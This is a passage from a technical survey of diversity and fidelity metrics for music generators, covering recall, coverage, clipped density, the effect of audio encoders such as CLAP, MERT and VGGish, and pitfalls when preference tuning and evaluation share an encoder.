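Only recall detects the fault in the third row, where every generated clip has an exact duplicate. The balls around the generated clips shrink to radius zero, so recall falls to 0. Coverage doesn't change, because a reference ball is covered whether it contains one generated clip or two.

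The last generator's clips are spaced exactly like the first's, but they lie between the two genres. Its output is just as varied, yet its recall and coverage are 0. Both measures can therefore fall when the output drifts away from the reference clips, as well as when it loses variety.

### Outliers and lost clusters

Naeem and colleagues tested the four measures on artificial data with 64 dimensions. When the reference and generated sets came from the same distribution, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, although a perfect generator should score about 1. Density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. As they moved the generated points away from the reference, a single outlier made precision or recall rise, while density and coverage kept falling.

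The same weakness appeared with generated images. Naeem and colleagues classed one image in eleven as an outlier, and many of these outliers were distorted. Adding them to the other images raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

An unusual recording in the reference set can make generated noise count as precise, because the ball around it is large. Density reduces this effect, because a clip that falls only in that ball adds $1/k$ to the total instead of the 1 it would add under precision.

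In another test, the reference data had ten clusters and the generated data gradually moved into one of them. Recall barely changed until that cluster held 90% of the generated points, whereas coverage fell steadily. Preference tuning might concentrate a model's output in a few genres in a similar way, so the result favours coverage over recall. However, coverage also depends on how many clips the evaluator generates.

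### The number of clips and neighbours

Naeem and colleagues derived the average coverage of a perfect generator. For large sets it is approximately

$$E[\text{coverage}]\approx 1-\Big(1+\frac MN\Big)^{-k}$$

A reference clip is uncovered only if its $k$ nearest neighbours in the combined sets are all reference clips. If the two sets are equally large and come from the same distribution, each neighbour is equally likely to be a reference clip or a generated one, so the average coverage is $1-2^{-k}$. This is 0.5 for $k=1$ and 0.97 for $k=5$. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k=5$ with 10,000 samples in each set. The result doesn't depend on the encoder or the kind of data. Precision and recall have no such formula, which makes it hard to know what a good score is.

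The formula also shows that coverage can miss a loss of variety when the generated sample is very large. Suppose half the reference set is guitar solos and half is techno, while the generator makes 10% guitar and 90% techno. Within each genre, its clips match the reference. Guitar is one fifth as common as it should be, so with equal set sizes and $k=5$, the coverage of guitar clips is $1-1.2^{-5}$, or 0.60. For techno it is 0.99, and the overall coverage is 0.80. With ten times as many generated clips, the overall coverage is above 0.99, because nearly every ball contains a generated clip, even in the underrepresented genre. A fair comparison between two models therefore requires equal numbers of generated clips.

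Small samples lower coverage. *Diff-A-Riff* (2024), which presents a generator of instrumental accompaniments, compares batches of 500 clips with 5,000 recordings. Even real music had a coverage of only 0.18 in this test, close to the 0.17 that the formula gives for $k=2$. The generator's best coverage, 0.17, was therefore almost as high as the test allowed.

Increasing $k$ raises the ceiling but makes the balls larger. In the two-genre example, the first generator has a coverage of 0.5 for $k$ up to 3. At $k=4$ it jumps to 1, because each genre has only four reference clips and every ball in the second genre now extends to the first. A genre with $k$ or fewer reference recordings can therefore look covered even if the generator never produces it.

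Splitting clips into short frames, as many FAD implementations do, also causes problems for these metrics. A frame's nearest neighbours may be other frames of the same clip, which makes the balls too small. Huang and colleagues found in preliminary tests that splitting noticeably worsened their results, so they used one embedding per clip.

### Many dimensions

In 512 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 163. Real embeddings don't fill all their dimensions evenly, so the effect is smaller, but a small difference in radius can still decide whether a clip falls inside a ball.

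Slight mismatches can also add up across dimensions. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) compared two clouds of points with the same centre but opposite correlations between their coordinates. As the number of dimensions grew, their versions of density and coverage both fell to 0, even though the clouds overlapped in any two dimensions.

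Something similar may have happened to *Diff-A-Riff*. The original test passed the reference recordings through the generator's own codec before comparing them with the generator's output. *Improving Musical Accompaniment Co-creation via Diffusion Transformers* (Nistal, Pasini and Lattner, 2024) retested the same trained model with unprocessed recordings. Coverage fell from 94% of the figure for real audio to at most half of it, and FAD rose from 0.03 to 0.42. The second test also used larger batches, but Nistal and colleagues attribute the change to the codec. A slight change in the sound can apparently lower coverage a great deal even when the music stays the same.

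A difference in one dimension can also go undetected when there are many others. *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, by Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), sets out simple checks with exact criteria for passing. In one, the two sets differ completely in one dimension and match in many others. When Salvy and colleagues ran this check on seven diversity measures, including recall and coverage, none passed. If only one direction of an embedding encoded whether a track has drums, a model that never used drums could still have high coverage.

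### Clipped density and clipped coverage

Because density has no upper limit, very typical clips can make up for bad ones. If the first generator in the example adds three bursts of noise far from all the music, its density falls from 1.75 to exactly 1, the score of a perfect generator, although three of its seven clips are noise.

Salvy and colleagues prevent this by counting each generated clip as at most 1. They also shrink any reference ball larger than the median to the median radius, which limits the influence of unusual recordings. Finally, they divide the result by the score the reference recordings get when compared with each other, and cap the quotient at 1. In the example, this clipped density is 4/7, or 0.57, which is the share of clips that aren't noise.

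Clipped coverage counts how many generated clips each reference ball contains, up to $k$:

$$\text{raw clipped coverage}=\frac1N\sum_i\min\Big(\frac1k\sum_j\mathbf 1\big[y_j\in B(x_i)\big],\,1\Big)$$

A ball with one generated clip then counts for less than a ball with five. Salvy and colleagues calibrate the raw score by calculating what a perfect generator would score if various shares of its clips were junk. A final score of 0.7 means the generated set covers the reference as well as a set with 70% perfect clips and 30% junk.

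For the generator that makes 10% guitar and 90% techno, ordinary coverage was 0.80. With $k=5$ and large sets of equal size, clipped coverage is 0.62. That is much closer to the true overlap of the two mixes, which is 0.6 (10% guitar plus 50% techno).

The calibration makes clipped coverage more sensitive to quality. If 30% of an otherwise perfect generator's clips are noise, ordinary coverage falls only from 0.97 to 0.93, but clipped coverage falls from 1 to 0.7. Clipped coverage could fall by the same amount if the generator missed a genre that makes up 30% of the reference set. Clipped density helps distinguish the two cases because it falls to 0.7 for the noise but stays high for the missing genre.

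Salvy and colleagues also tested their measures on music, using the CLAP encoder and the middle seven seconds of tracks from the Free Music Archive. Two random sets of 50,000 tracks had a clipped density of 0.988 and a clipped coverage of 0.998. When the two sets contained different genres, clipped coverage fell only to 0.875. They point out that many tracks belong to several genres but were sorted by only one. Even so, a generator could apparently leave out many of the archive's genre labels and still score well with this encoder.

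Neither version passes every test in the benchmark by Räisä and colleagues. By Salvy and colleagues' own count, clipped coverage fails about half of the tests. Two of those scores, 0.947 and 0.941, are just below the required 0.95.

A different approach is to locate the imbalance instead of scoring it. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, found that image generators with good fidelity and coverage still concentrated on certain regions. They train a network to estimate, for each item, the ratio

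$$r(x)=\frac{2p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the reference and generated probabilities. The ratio is 1 where the two match, and it lies between 0 and 2. In the example it would be 1.67 for guitar, which the generator makes too rarely, and 0.71 for techno. Xu and colleagues tested it on images and on data about gut bacteria, so its value for music is unknown.

### Eleven levels of degradation

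The most direct comparison of these measures on music is in the study where Huang and colleagues chose MAD. They made music worse in four ways, each at eleven levels, and checked whether each measure put the levels in the right order. Each level had 5,000 clips of 30 seconds, except in the fidelity series, which used all of FMA-Pop.

- **Fidelity:** they added random noise to the songs, with a standard deviation rising from 0 to 0.2.
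- **Musicality:** they moved notes in digital scores by up to six semitones and 0.2 seconds, then turned the scores into audio. The share of notes they altered rose from 0 to 50%.
- **Context:** they had the small version of MusicGen compose in blocks of 1 to 15 seconds, with access only to the previous block. Shorter blocks gave less coherent music.
- **Diversity:** they had the same model generate 5,000 clips from a pool of prompts that shrank from 2,500 to one.

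The score is Kendall's rank correlation. Eleven levels form 55 pairs, and the correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by 55. A score of 0.87 means about 51 pairs are in the right order, and 0.31 means about 36. Guessing would give about 0. The table shows averages over six encoders, with FMA-Pop as the reference set. MMD is the kernel distance used in KAD, and MAUVE is the measure used in MAD.

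| Measure | Fidelity | Musicality | Context | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| FAD | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| MMD | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| MAUVE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.23 | 0.39 |
| Density | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.31 |

Recall was best at detecting the loss of diversity and varied least between encoders on that series. Coverage came second. But both also ranked the noise levels perfectly, and recall was the best metric for detecting wrong notes. Both fell when only the quality changed, so neither measures variety alone. A drop in recall after tuning could mean that the music has become less varied, worse or just different.

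Precision and density are expected to score low in the diversity column, since a pure measure of quality should ignore variety. They should do well in the musicality and context columns, but there they barely beat guessing or do worse. Precision and recall therefore don't separate quality from variety as intended. If recall falls while precision holds steady, an evaluator can't assume that only variety has changed, because precision may have missed a loss of quality.

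The choice of reference set explains some of the errors. When Huang and colleagues used the least degraded set of each series as the reference, recall, coverage, FAD and MAUVE came close to perfect scores, while precision and density remained poor. This suggests comparing a tuned model's clips with the untuned model's as well as with human music, although any change in the sound would still count as a departure from the reference.

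A larger limitation of the diversity series is that Huang and colleagues reduced variety by using fewer prompts, without changing the generator. Clips from the same prompt therefore varied as much as they normally do with MusicGen at every level. The study tests whether a measure detects a narrower range of prompts, but not whether it detects a collapsed model that produces nearly the same output each time.

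These measures would be much weaker at detecting such a collapse. Suppose a generator matches the reference perfectly and makes two clips for each of 2,500 prompts, with a reference set of 5,000 clips and $k=5$. Its coverage is at most 0.97. If it then starts to return the same clip both times, coverage only falls to 0.87, because it still makes 2,500 different clips. If the evaluation used one clip per prompt, coverage wouldn't fall at all.

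The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues reported only the best setting for each pair of measure and encoder. They tried several layers of the network and several ways of averaging over time, then chose the setting with the best average score over the four series. One encoder had 24 possible settings, while two others had only two each. Recall still scored 0.91 and 0.78 on diversity with those two encoders, so the search doesn't explain its lead. But someone who picks a layer without such a search may get worse results.

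Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. A measure that fell by 0.001 at each level would score a perfect 1, although random variation could easily hide such a small change. The range of levels is also extreme, since going from 2,500 prompts to one removes far more variety than tuning is likely to. The difference between 2,500 and 2,000 prompts, however, may be too small to matter.

### Recall and coverage on real generators

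Results for actual generators show that treating recall and coverage simply as measures of diversity leaves out a lot, but developers often do so. *Controllable Video-to-Music Generation with Multiple Time-Varying Conditions* (2025), for example, describes coverage as reflecting the richness of the generated music.

*Presto! Distilling Steps and Layers for Accelerating Music Generation* (Novack, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports density, recall and coverage for a diffusion model before and after distillation, which trains a fast version of a model to reproduce the output of the slow one. The fast versions, Presto-S and Presto-LS, need four steps instead of the original's 80. The prompts were captions from the Song Describer collection and the reference set was its recordings, leaving out music with vocals.

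| Generator | FAD | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Presto-S | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Presto-LS | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| MusicGen-large | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Presto-S has half the recall of the original model but a fifth more coverage, and FAD barely changed. Recall alone would suggest that distillation removed much of the model's variety, while coverage alone would suggest that variety increased. The two measures also rank the other generators differently, since Stable Audio Open has more than twice the recall of MusicGen-large but lower coverage.

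The doubling of density suggests that Presto-S makes more clips in regions where real music is common. This would put clips into more reference balls and raise coverage. It would also shrink the balls around the generated clips, so that fewer reference clips fall inside them, lowering recall. The toy example shows an extreme version of this pattern. A model with clips at −4, 6 and 16 has a recall of 1 and a coverage of 0, and replacing them with the four clips in the first row lowers recall to 0.5 and raises coverage to 0.5.

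The fall in recall could therefore reflect lost variety, fewer stray clips or both. Variety could have fallen even though coverage rose. Salvy and colleagues found that clipped coverage rose when they moderately restricted an image generator's random input, which is a standard way to trade variety for quality. Better coverage of common kinds of picture outweighed any loss of rare ones. The score fell only when they restricted the input further. Comparing the generated clips with each other, for example by average pairwise distance, would help to interpret the Presto results.

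Novack and colleagues also discarded the clips that fitted their prompts least well. This selection alone, with no change to the model, improved the match to the text and maintained or improved overall quality, but it reduced diversity. In the TuneJury experiment, by contrast, selecting the clips with the highest reward left average distance roughly unchanged or increased it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different generators, selection rules and measures.

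None of these scores measures variety within a prompt. In principle, evaluators could calculate recall and coverage separately for each prompt, but captioned collections usually have only one recording per description. Even with suitable references, the samples would be small. Stein and colleagues had about 100 generated images per class and considered that too few for robust nearest-neighbour estimates.

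*Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training* (2025) reports two kinds of diversity. Recall and coverage measure the overall range of outputs, using one clip for each of 4,875 captions. The CLAP Conditional Diversity Score measures diversity among clips with the same prompt. It is the within-prompt distance that Cideron and colleagues had already used for music, calculated with a different encoder. This score requires no reference recordings and works with a few clips per prompt.

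## How the choice of audio encoder changes the verdict

The CLAP Conditional Diversity Score and Cideron and colleagues' distance can give conflicting results for the same clips because they use different encoders. Changing the encoder can also change the result of every other measure described so far, because all of them are computed from embeddings rather than the audio itself. If an encoder maps two different clips to nearly the same point, measures based on its embeddings will miss the difference between them.

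### What the main encoders learn

VGGish is a classifier. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes its training data as YouTube videos with about 3,000 labels, each attached to a whole video. Some labels have little to do with the sound, since a video can show an object that makes no noise. Training does not reward a classifier for separating two clips with the same label, so it encourages VGGish to separate bagpipes from piano but does little to make it separate two piano pieces.

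CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) combines an audio encoder with a text encoder. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each recording and its own caption, and lowers it for other recordings' captions. Captions usually name instruments, genre and mood, but rarely describe a melody. The embeddings also lose some of what captions do describe. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) edited captions of real recordings by swapping one property between two instruments, such as their timbre or which of them played the lead. None of the four contrastive models they tested could reliably distinguish the original caption from the edited one.

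MERT learns from unlabeled music by predicting features of hidden parts of recordings, including their pitch content. These predictions depend on pitch and rhythm, so the embedding has to retain some information about both.

Codecs such as EnCodec, and the similar autoencoders inside many diffusion models, are trained to reconstruct audio from their embeddings, so the embeddings preserve details of the waveform, including noise and distortion. This training does not encourage the embeddings of two performances of the same tune to be close together.

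| Encoder | Training task | Audio it takes in at once | Numbers per embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | Predict video labels | 0.96 seconds | 128 |
| CLAP (LAION version) | Match audio to captions | 10 seconds | 512 |
| MERT | Predict hidden parts of music | 5 seconds | 768 or 1,024 |
| EnCodec | Compress and rebuild audio | Varies by version | 128 |

The same recordings can form different clusters under different encoders. *AutoMashup* (2025) reports a clustering of 42 vocal and instrumental tracks separated from 21 songs. With CLAP, the tracks formed three clusters, dominated respectively by vocals, instruments and synthetic voices. With MERT, they formed only two, and each mixed vocals with instruments. A generator that stopped producing vocals would lose whole clusters under CLAP but perhaps none under MERT.

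### Two melodies that fit one caption

The prompt "slow solo cello in D minor" fits many melodies. Suppose that in one encoder, timbre accounts for 95% of each embedding's squared length and melody for 5%. Two cello clips with unrelated melodies then have a cosine similarity of 0.95, or a cosine distance of 0.05. In an encoder with the opposite weights, their distance would be 0.95. The table shows the Vendi scores of two sets of ten clips under each encoder.

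| | Timbre-heavy encoder | Melody-heavy encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ten melodies on the cello | 1.33 | 9.90 |
| One melody on ten instruments | 9.90 | 1.33 |

Each encoder gives a count of almost ten distinct clips for one set and barely more than one for the other, but which set gets the higher count depends on the encoder.

CLAP's training pulls both cello clips towards the same caption, but this doesn't necessarily place them close to each other. If two clips each have a cosine of $s$ with a caption, their cosine with each other is at least $2s^2-1$. This bound is 0.81 for $s=0.95$, but Huang and colleagues measured average similarities between clip and prompt of only 0.19 to 0.41 for seven music generators. At 0.41 the bound is −0.66, which rules out very little, so finding out how well CLAP separates melodies requires a test.

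Roy, Liang and Herremans (2026), in *MERIT*, tested whether an encoder placed clips with the same melody closer together than clips with different melodies. To make the clips, they had a music generator follow the melody of an existing recording while a random text prompt set the style. They built similar tests for rhythm and timbre, taking timbre to mean the type of instrument. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

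| Encoder | Melody | Rhythm | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 78.5% | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| MERT | 79.2% | 83.4% | 87.4% |

Both encoders respond to melody, but less reliably than to rhythm or timbre. The melody figures may even be too high, because an encoder could sometimes have found the right clip by its rhythm. Music experts rated the same-melody pairs 60 out of 100 for similarity in melody and 53 for similarity in rhythm.

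An encoder's embeddings can also contain information that hardly affects the distances between them. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) trained small models to predict properties of a sound from its CLAP embedding. These models could reliably recover loudness, reverberation, brightness and relative pitch. But if a property accounts for 1% of an embedding's squared length, the cosine similarity between two embeddings changes by only about 0.01 when that property goes from identical to unrelated, even if a trained model can predict it perfectly. Saying that CLAP "ignores" a property therefore usually means that it has little weight in the cosine similarity. Some other encoders do discard loudness entirely because of how they are designed.

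Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, calls the changes that leave an encoder's output nearly unchanged its approximate invariance set. If $\Phi$ is the encoder and $\tilde x$ an altered version of clip $x$, then

$$\Phi(\tilde x)\approx\Phi(x)\ \text{for all } x \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{FAD}\to 0$$

A set of such versions of one clip therefore has an average distance near 0 and a Vendi score near 1.

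Jeong altered recordings of speech and everyday sounds and measured how much FAD changed with each of six encoders. Scores are on a logarithmic scale where 1 is the largest change that any alteration produced with that encoder. Raising the pitch by one semitone scored 0.36 with VGGish and 0.04 with Whisper, a speech recogniser. Reversing the sounds or shuffling short pieces of them scored an average of 0.50 with Whisper and 0.04 with EnCodec. Jeong considers VGGish's sensitivity to small pitch shifts a fault because it penalises natural variation. In a diversity measure, the same sensitivity could make one tune in several keys look like several tunes. Jeong didn't test music, so the sizes of these effects may differ for music.

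### Layers, averaging and clip length

An embedding depends on which layer of the encoder it comes from. Each layer of a network such as MERT produces its own list of numbers for every moment of the clip. In *Addressing Emotion Bias in Music Emotion Recognition and Generation*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2024) used each of MERT's 12 layers to predict how positive the emotion in a clip was. The share of variance explained rose from 33% with the first layer to 56% with the seventh and eighth, then fell to 36% with the last. Using the last layer by default may therefore give an embedding that reflects emotion poorly.

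Huang and colleagues found that the best settings also depended on the measure. With a larger MERT model, recall worked best with layer 6 averaged over time, coverage with the first time step of layer 6, and MAUVE with the maximum of each entry in layer 24. A setting that suits one diversity measure may therefore be a poor choice for another.

Averaging embeddings over time can erase melody. Suppose an encoder embeds each note separately, and two cello clips contain the same notes in a different order. Their average embeddings are identical, so the measured distance between the clips is 0. Taking the maximum of each entry over time also gives a distance of 0. Either method can capture note order only if the embedding at each moment also reflects what came before or after it.

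Clip length matters for a similar reason. Suppose CLAP processes music in 10-second windows, and 60% of each embedding's squared length is common to all clips for a prompt. The other 40% is specific to each window and unrelated between windows. Two 10-second clips then have a cosine distance of 0.4. If the clips last 30 seconds and the evaluator averages three windows, the specific parts partly cancel out and the distance falls to 0.18. Longer clips would look more alike even though the model had lost no variety. Very short clips are a different problem, because CLAP repeats and pads them to fill its window. Comparisons between models therefore need clips of equal length.

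### Spaces in which everything looks similar

In some embedding spaces, even unrelated music has a high cosine similarity. In the MERIT tests, clips with different melodies were on average only 0.034 further apart in MERT's space than clips with the same melody, and the gap for rhythm was 0.048. MERT still ranked most of the pairs correctly, so small differences in its distances can be meaningful.

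High baseline similarity affects some measures more than others. It shrinks average cosine distances but can leave the ratio between them unchanged. Suppose 90% of every embedding's squared length comes from a part that is the same for all music. In the remaining 10%, human recordings have a cosine of 0 with each other, while a model's clips have a cosine of 0.5. The full cosines are then 0.9 for the human recordings and 0.95 for the model's clips, which gives average distances of 0.10 and 0.05. The model has half the human spread, as it would without the shared part.

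The Vendi score distorts this comparison because a large loss of diversity can look small in a space with high baseline similarity. For ten clips, the score is 1.65 for the human recordings and 1.33 for the model, so the model appears to have 80% of the human variety. Without the shared part, the scores would be 10 and 5.35, and the model would have 54%.

Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, a method for tracing which training songs influenced a generated clip, use a check that would also reveal this problem. For the $M$ similarity scores of one clip, with mean $\mu$, they compute

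$$p=\frac{M\mu^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

and then average $p$ over clips. If one clip has similarities of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 with three others, $p$ is 0.9997. Nearly all of each score is then a constant offset.

Subtracting the average embedding of a fixed set of human music from each clip's embedding removes the part the embeddings share. However, if a model's clips all lie close to that average, rescaling the results to length 1 magnifies tiny differences between them. Evaluators can avoid this by skipping the rescaling and comparing the squared distances between the model's clips with those between clips of human music.

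### Which encoder detects a narrower range of prompts

In Huang and colleagues' series with a shrinking pool of prompts, the choice of encoder affected how well the metrics detected lost variety. Averaged over MAUVE and recall, VGGish had the highest rank correlation with the true order, at 0.87, compared with 0.76 for MERT and 0.67 for CLAP. In the series with increasingly wrong notes, the correlation was 0.75 for MERT but only 0.53 for VGGish and 0.51 for CLAP.

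The design of the test may explain VGGish's lead. Fewer prompts mean fewer genres and instruments, which a classifier of sounds should detect. No series kept the instruments the same while making the melodies more alike, so VGGish's result doesn't show that it would detect a model that has started repeating its melodies.

The ranking of encoders also changes with the measure. The table gives correlations only for the diversity series. Huang and colleagues also used the internal layers of MusicGen and Jukebox, another music generator, as encoders.

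| Encoder | MAUVE | Recall | Coverage | FAD | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| CLAP | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| MERT | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Jukebox | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| MusicGen-medium | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

CLAP is far better than VGGish at ordering the levels of diversity when the measure is FAD, but both encoders average 0.74 across all five measures. The encoder and the measure have to be chosen together, because a result for one pairing is weak evidence about another.

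FAD with VGGish also failed most clearly on wrong notes. Its correlation was −0.69, so in about 46 of 55 comparisons it scored the music with more wrong notes as closer to human music.

### Tuned with one encoder and judged with another

Bai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that different encoders can lead to different verdicts on tuning. They tuned copies of one music generator to lower the FAD of whole sets of clips, computed with either CLAP or the generator's own autoencoder. Their reference sets were the part of Song Describer without vocals and ALIM, the licensed instrumental collection on which they had trained the generator.

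The table shows each tuned copy's win rate, which is the share of 1,000 samples of 40 clips in which it had a lower FAD than the original. A win rate of 50% means no consistent change.

| Tuned to lower FAD with | Autoencoder, ALIM | Autoencoder, Song Describer | CLAP, ALIM | CLAP, Song Describer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, ALIM | 70.5% | 58.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Autoencoder, Song Describer | 61.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
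| CLAP, ALIM | 61.5% | 50.2% | 73.5% | 29.9% |
| CLAP, Song Describer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.4% | 83.2% |

The first copy moved closer to human music in the autoencoder's space and further from it in CLAP's, while the last copy did the reverse. Either copy would look like a success if a paper reported only the results from the encoder used to tune that copy.

In the third row, tuning with CLAP and ALIM also improved results on the autoencoder version with the same reference set, but usually worsened them on the CLAP version with Song Describer as the reference set. Here, changing the reference set did more harm than changing the encoder.

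The extreme percentages measure how consistent a change was, not how large. The 83.2% corresponds to a fall in FAD from 0.260 to 0.251, or about 3%. The samples also suit the autoencoder better than CLAP. Forty clips give more than 73,000 autoencoder embeddings in a 32-dimensional space, but only 360 CLAP embeddings in a 512-dimensional one.

Encoders don't always conflict like this. Bai and colleagues tuned the generator to lower the FAD of individual songs, using the autoencoder and ALIM. The tuned generator won 93.9% of comparisons on the measure it was tuned on and 83.9% on the CLAP version. They suggest that part of the gain came from narrowing the gap between the statistics of one song and those of a whole collection, which would help with any encoder. None of these figures measures diversity, but the usual diversity measures are computed from the same embeddings as FAD's covariance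 term, so their results could also conflict between encoders.

### What listening tests show about encoders

In the 2023 listening test by Gui and colleagues, per-song FAD predicted ratings of both acoustic and musical quality best with two versions of CLAP, and poorly with VGGish. With VGGish as the encoder and MusicCaps as the reference set, four of the five recordings with the highest FAD were of bagpipes. Gui and colleagues suggest that a very recognisable class may produce unusual embeddings. If so, a few bagpipe tunes could raise a generator's measured diversity more than many new melodies would.

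In Huang and colleagues' comparison of seven generators, switching the encoder from VGGish to CLAP did not make FAD better at ranking them. Its rank correlation with human preferences was low, at 0.14, with both encoders.

Tailleur and colleagues ran a similar comparison on environmental sounds such as rain, footsteps and barking dogs. They correlated FAD with listeners' ratings of nine sound generators in seven categories. The correlation was below 0.1 with VGGish and above 0.5 with a version of PANNs, a family of classifiers trained on labels that people assigned to the audio itself. MERT and the music version of CLAP did poorly, which suggests that encoders work best on the kind of sound they were trained on. But VGGish is also a classifier trained on everyday sounds, so label quality may matter too.

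The number of dimensions explains little of this. When Tailleur and colleagues reduced every embedding to VGGish's 128 dimensions, the correlations fell by only about 0.01.

The name "CLAP" also covers several encoders. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (Biswas and Villemoes, 2025) compared FAD with 66 listeners' ratings of compressed speech and music. The correlation was 0.85 when FAD used the music version of LAION's CLAP, but only 0.54 when it used Microsoft's CLAP. Tailleur and colleagues found Microsoft's version better on environmental sounds. In the Biswas and Villemoes study, correlations for codec embeddings ranged from 0.38 for EnCodec to 0.70 for a higher-fidelity codec, so even an encoder trained to preserve the waveform can be a poor basis for measuring sound quality.

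Papers still use the name FAD for distances computed with different encoders. *AudioGAR* (2026) computes it with VGGish and reports a separate Fréchet distance with PANNs, while *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization* (2026) uses LAION's CLAP. These listening tests all concern quality or fit to a category, so an encoder that predicts their ratings well may still measure variety poorly.

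### When the reward and the diversity measure share an encoder

Researchers often use preference tuning to favor clips with high CLAP similarity to their prompts, as Ziv and colleagues do. An evaluator who then measures diversity with CLAP is using the same embedding space in which tuning moved the clips.

If each clip's embedding has a cosine of $s$ with the prompt's embedding, and the clips are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is $s^2$. Raising $s$ therefore makes clips for the same prompt more alike, but the effect is small at realistic values. When Bai and colleagues tuned their generator on this reward, the average similarity to the prompt rose only from 0.300 to 0.317, which would raise the cosine between clips from 0.09 to 0.10. A much larger fall in CLAP diversity would need another explanation.

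Rewards that predict human taste can have a stronger effect. Bai and colleagues trained their aesthetics model on CLAP embeddings and also computed the Vendi score from CLAP. Such a reward can favour any region of the CLAP space, and tuning may concentrate the clips in that region.

The timbre-heavy encoder from the cello example shows how this could mislead. Suppose a model plays ten unrelated melodies on ten instruments, which gives a Vendi score of 10 with either encoder. If tuning with a reward that favours the cello makes the model play all ten melodies on that instrument, the timbre-heavy score falls to 1.33, although all the melodic variety remains. If tuning instead makes the model repeat one melody on ten instruments, the same encoder gives 9.90, so the score barely reflects the lost melodic variety.

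The second case can arise even when the reward doesn't respond to melody. If developers train a generator on a few winning clips, it may copy their melodies along with the features that earned the reward. A shared encoder can exaggerate the changes that the reward causes directly and miss the side effects.

Rewarding diversity is even riskier, because the generator can raise the score by exploiting quirks of the encoder, as with the excessive drums that Cideron and colleagues noticed. A higher score from the encoder used for the reward shows that the optimisation worked, but evidence that the music became more varied has to come from listeners or from an encoder not used in training.

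Using MusicGen as the encoder can create a similar circularity, because it may favour music that resembles MusicGen's own output. Huang and colleagues chose MERT for MAD partly to avoid judging generators with another generator, although MusicGen's embeddings were better at detecting wrong notes.

### How well the remedies work

Li, Gui and colleagues average FAD over many encoders to reduce the bias of any single one. But a plain average gives most weight to the encoder with the largest FAD values, and the scales can differ greatly. In Jeong's tests, FAD reached 148.8 with EnCodec but barely 1.0 with CLAP.

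Suppose model A has an FAD of 20 with EnCodec and 0.8 with CLAP, and model B has 22 and 0.2. Model A has the better average, 10.4 compared with 11.1, although model B is much closer to the reference with CLAP and only slightly further away with EnCodec. Jeong's normalisation puts the encoders on a common scale:

$$S=\frac{\log(1+\mathrm{FAD})}{\log(1+\mathrm{FAD}_{\max})}$$

Here $\mathrm{FAD}_{\max}$ is the encoder's largest value in a fixed set of tests. With maxima of 148.8 and 1.0, the averages become 0.73 for A and 0.44 for B, and the order reverses. Jeong regards combining encoders in a principled way as an open problem. Reporting each result separately avoids choosing weights.

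Agreement between encoders is less informative when the encoders are similar. CLAP and MERT both respond least reliably to melody, so both could miss the same repeated tune. Adding a second version of CLAP would help even less than adding MERT.

Ranks avoid the problem of scale, and Han and colleagues use them in ARIA when a few extreme scores would otherwise dominate an average. But ranks discard the size of a difference. A tuned model ranks second to the original whether it keeps 99% of the original's spread or 20%. Ranks are useful for checking whether encoders agree on the order of several models, but measuring the size of the loss requires the raw values.

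Comparing generated clips with human music makes their similarity scores easier to interpret. Han and colleagues compare the similarity within a group of tracks with that of 200 random groups of real tracks. Suppose ten generated clips have an average cosine similarity of 0.93, while random groups of ten human recordings average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The generated clips are then three standard deviations more alike than a typical human group. This figure measures how unusual the similarity is, but it grows with group size. The ratio of the average cosine distances (one minus the similarity), 0.07 to 0.10, is a better measure of how much variety is missing. Random groups are best suited to judging diversity pooled across prompts, because good answers to one prompt should be more alike than random recordings.

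Calibration can't restore information that an encoder leaves out. If the encoder ignores melody, a model that uses the same melody in every output can appear as varied as human music.

Training an encoder for similarity addresses that problem directly. Roy and colleagues added three small networks to MERT, one each for melody, rhythm and timbre, and trained them on clips that matched in one respect and differed in others. The melody network was right in 99.9% of the melody tests but only 58.4% of the rhythm tests and 60.4% of the timbre tests. An evaluator could use such networks to report separate diversity scores for melody, rhythm and timbre, and see which has fallen.

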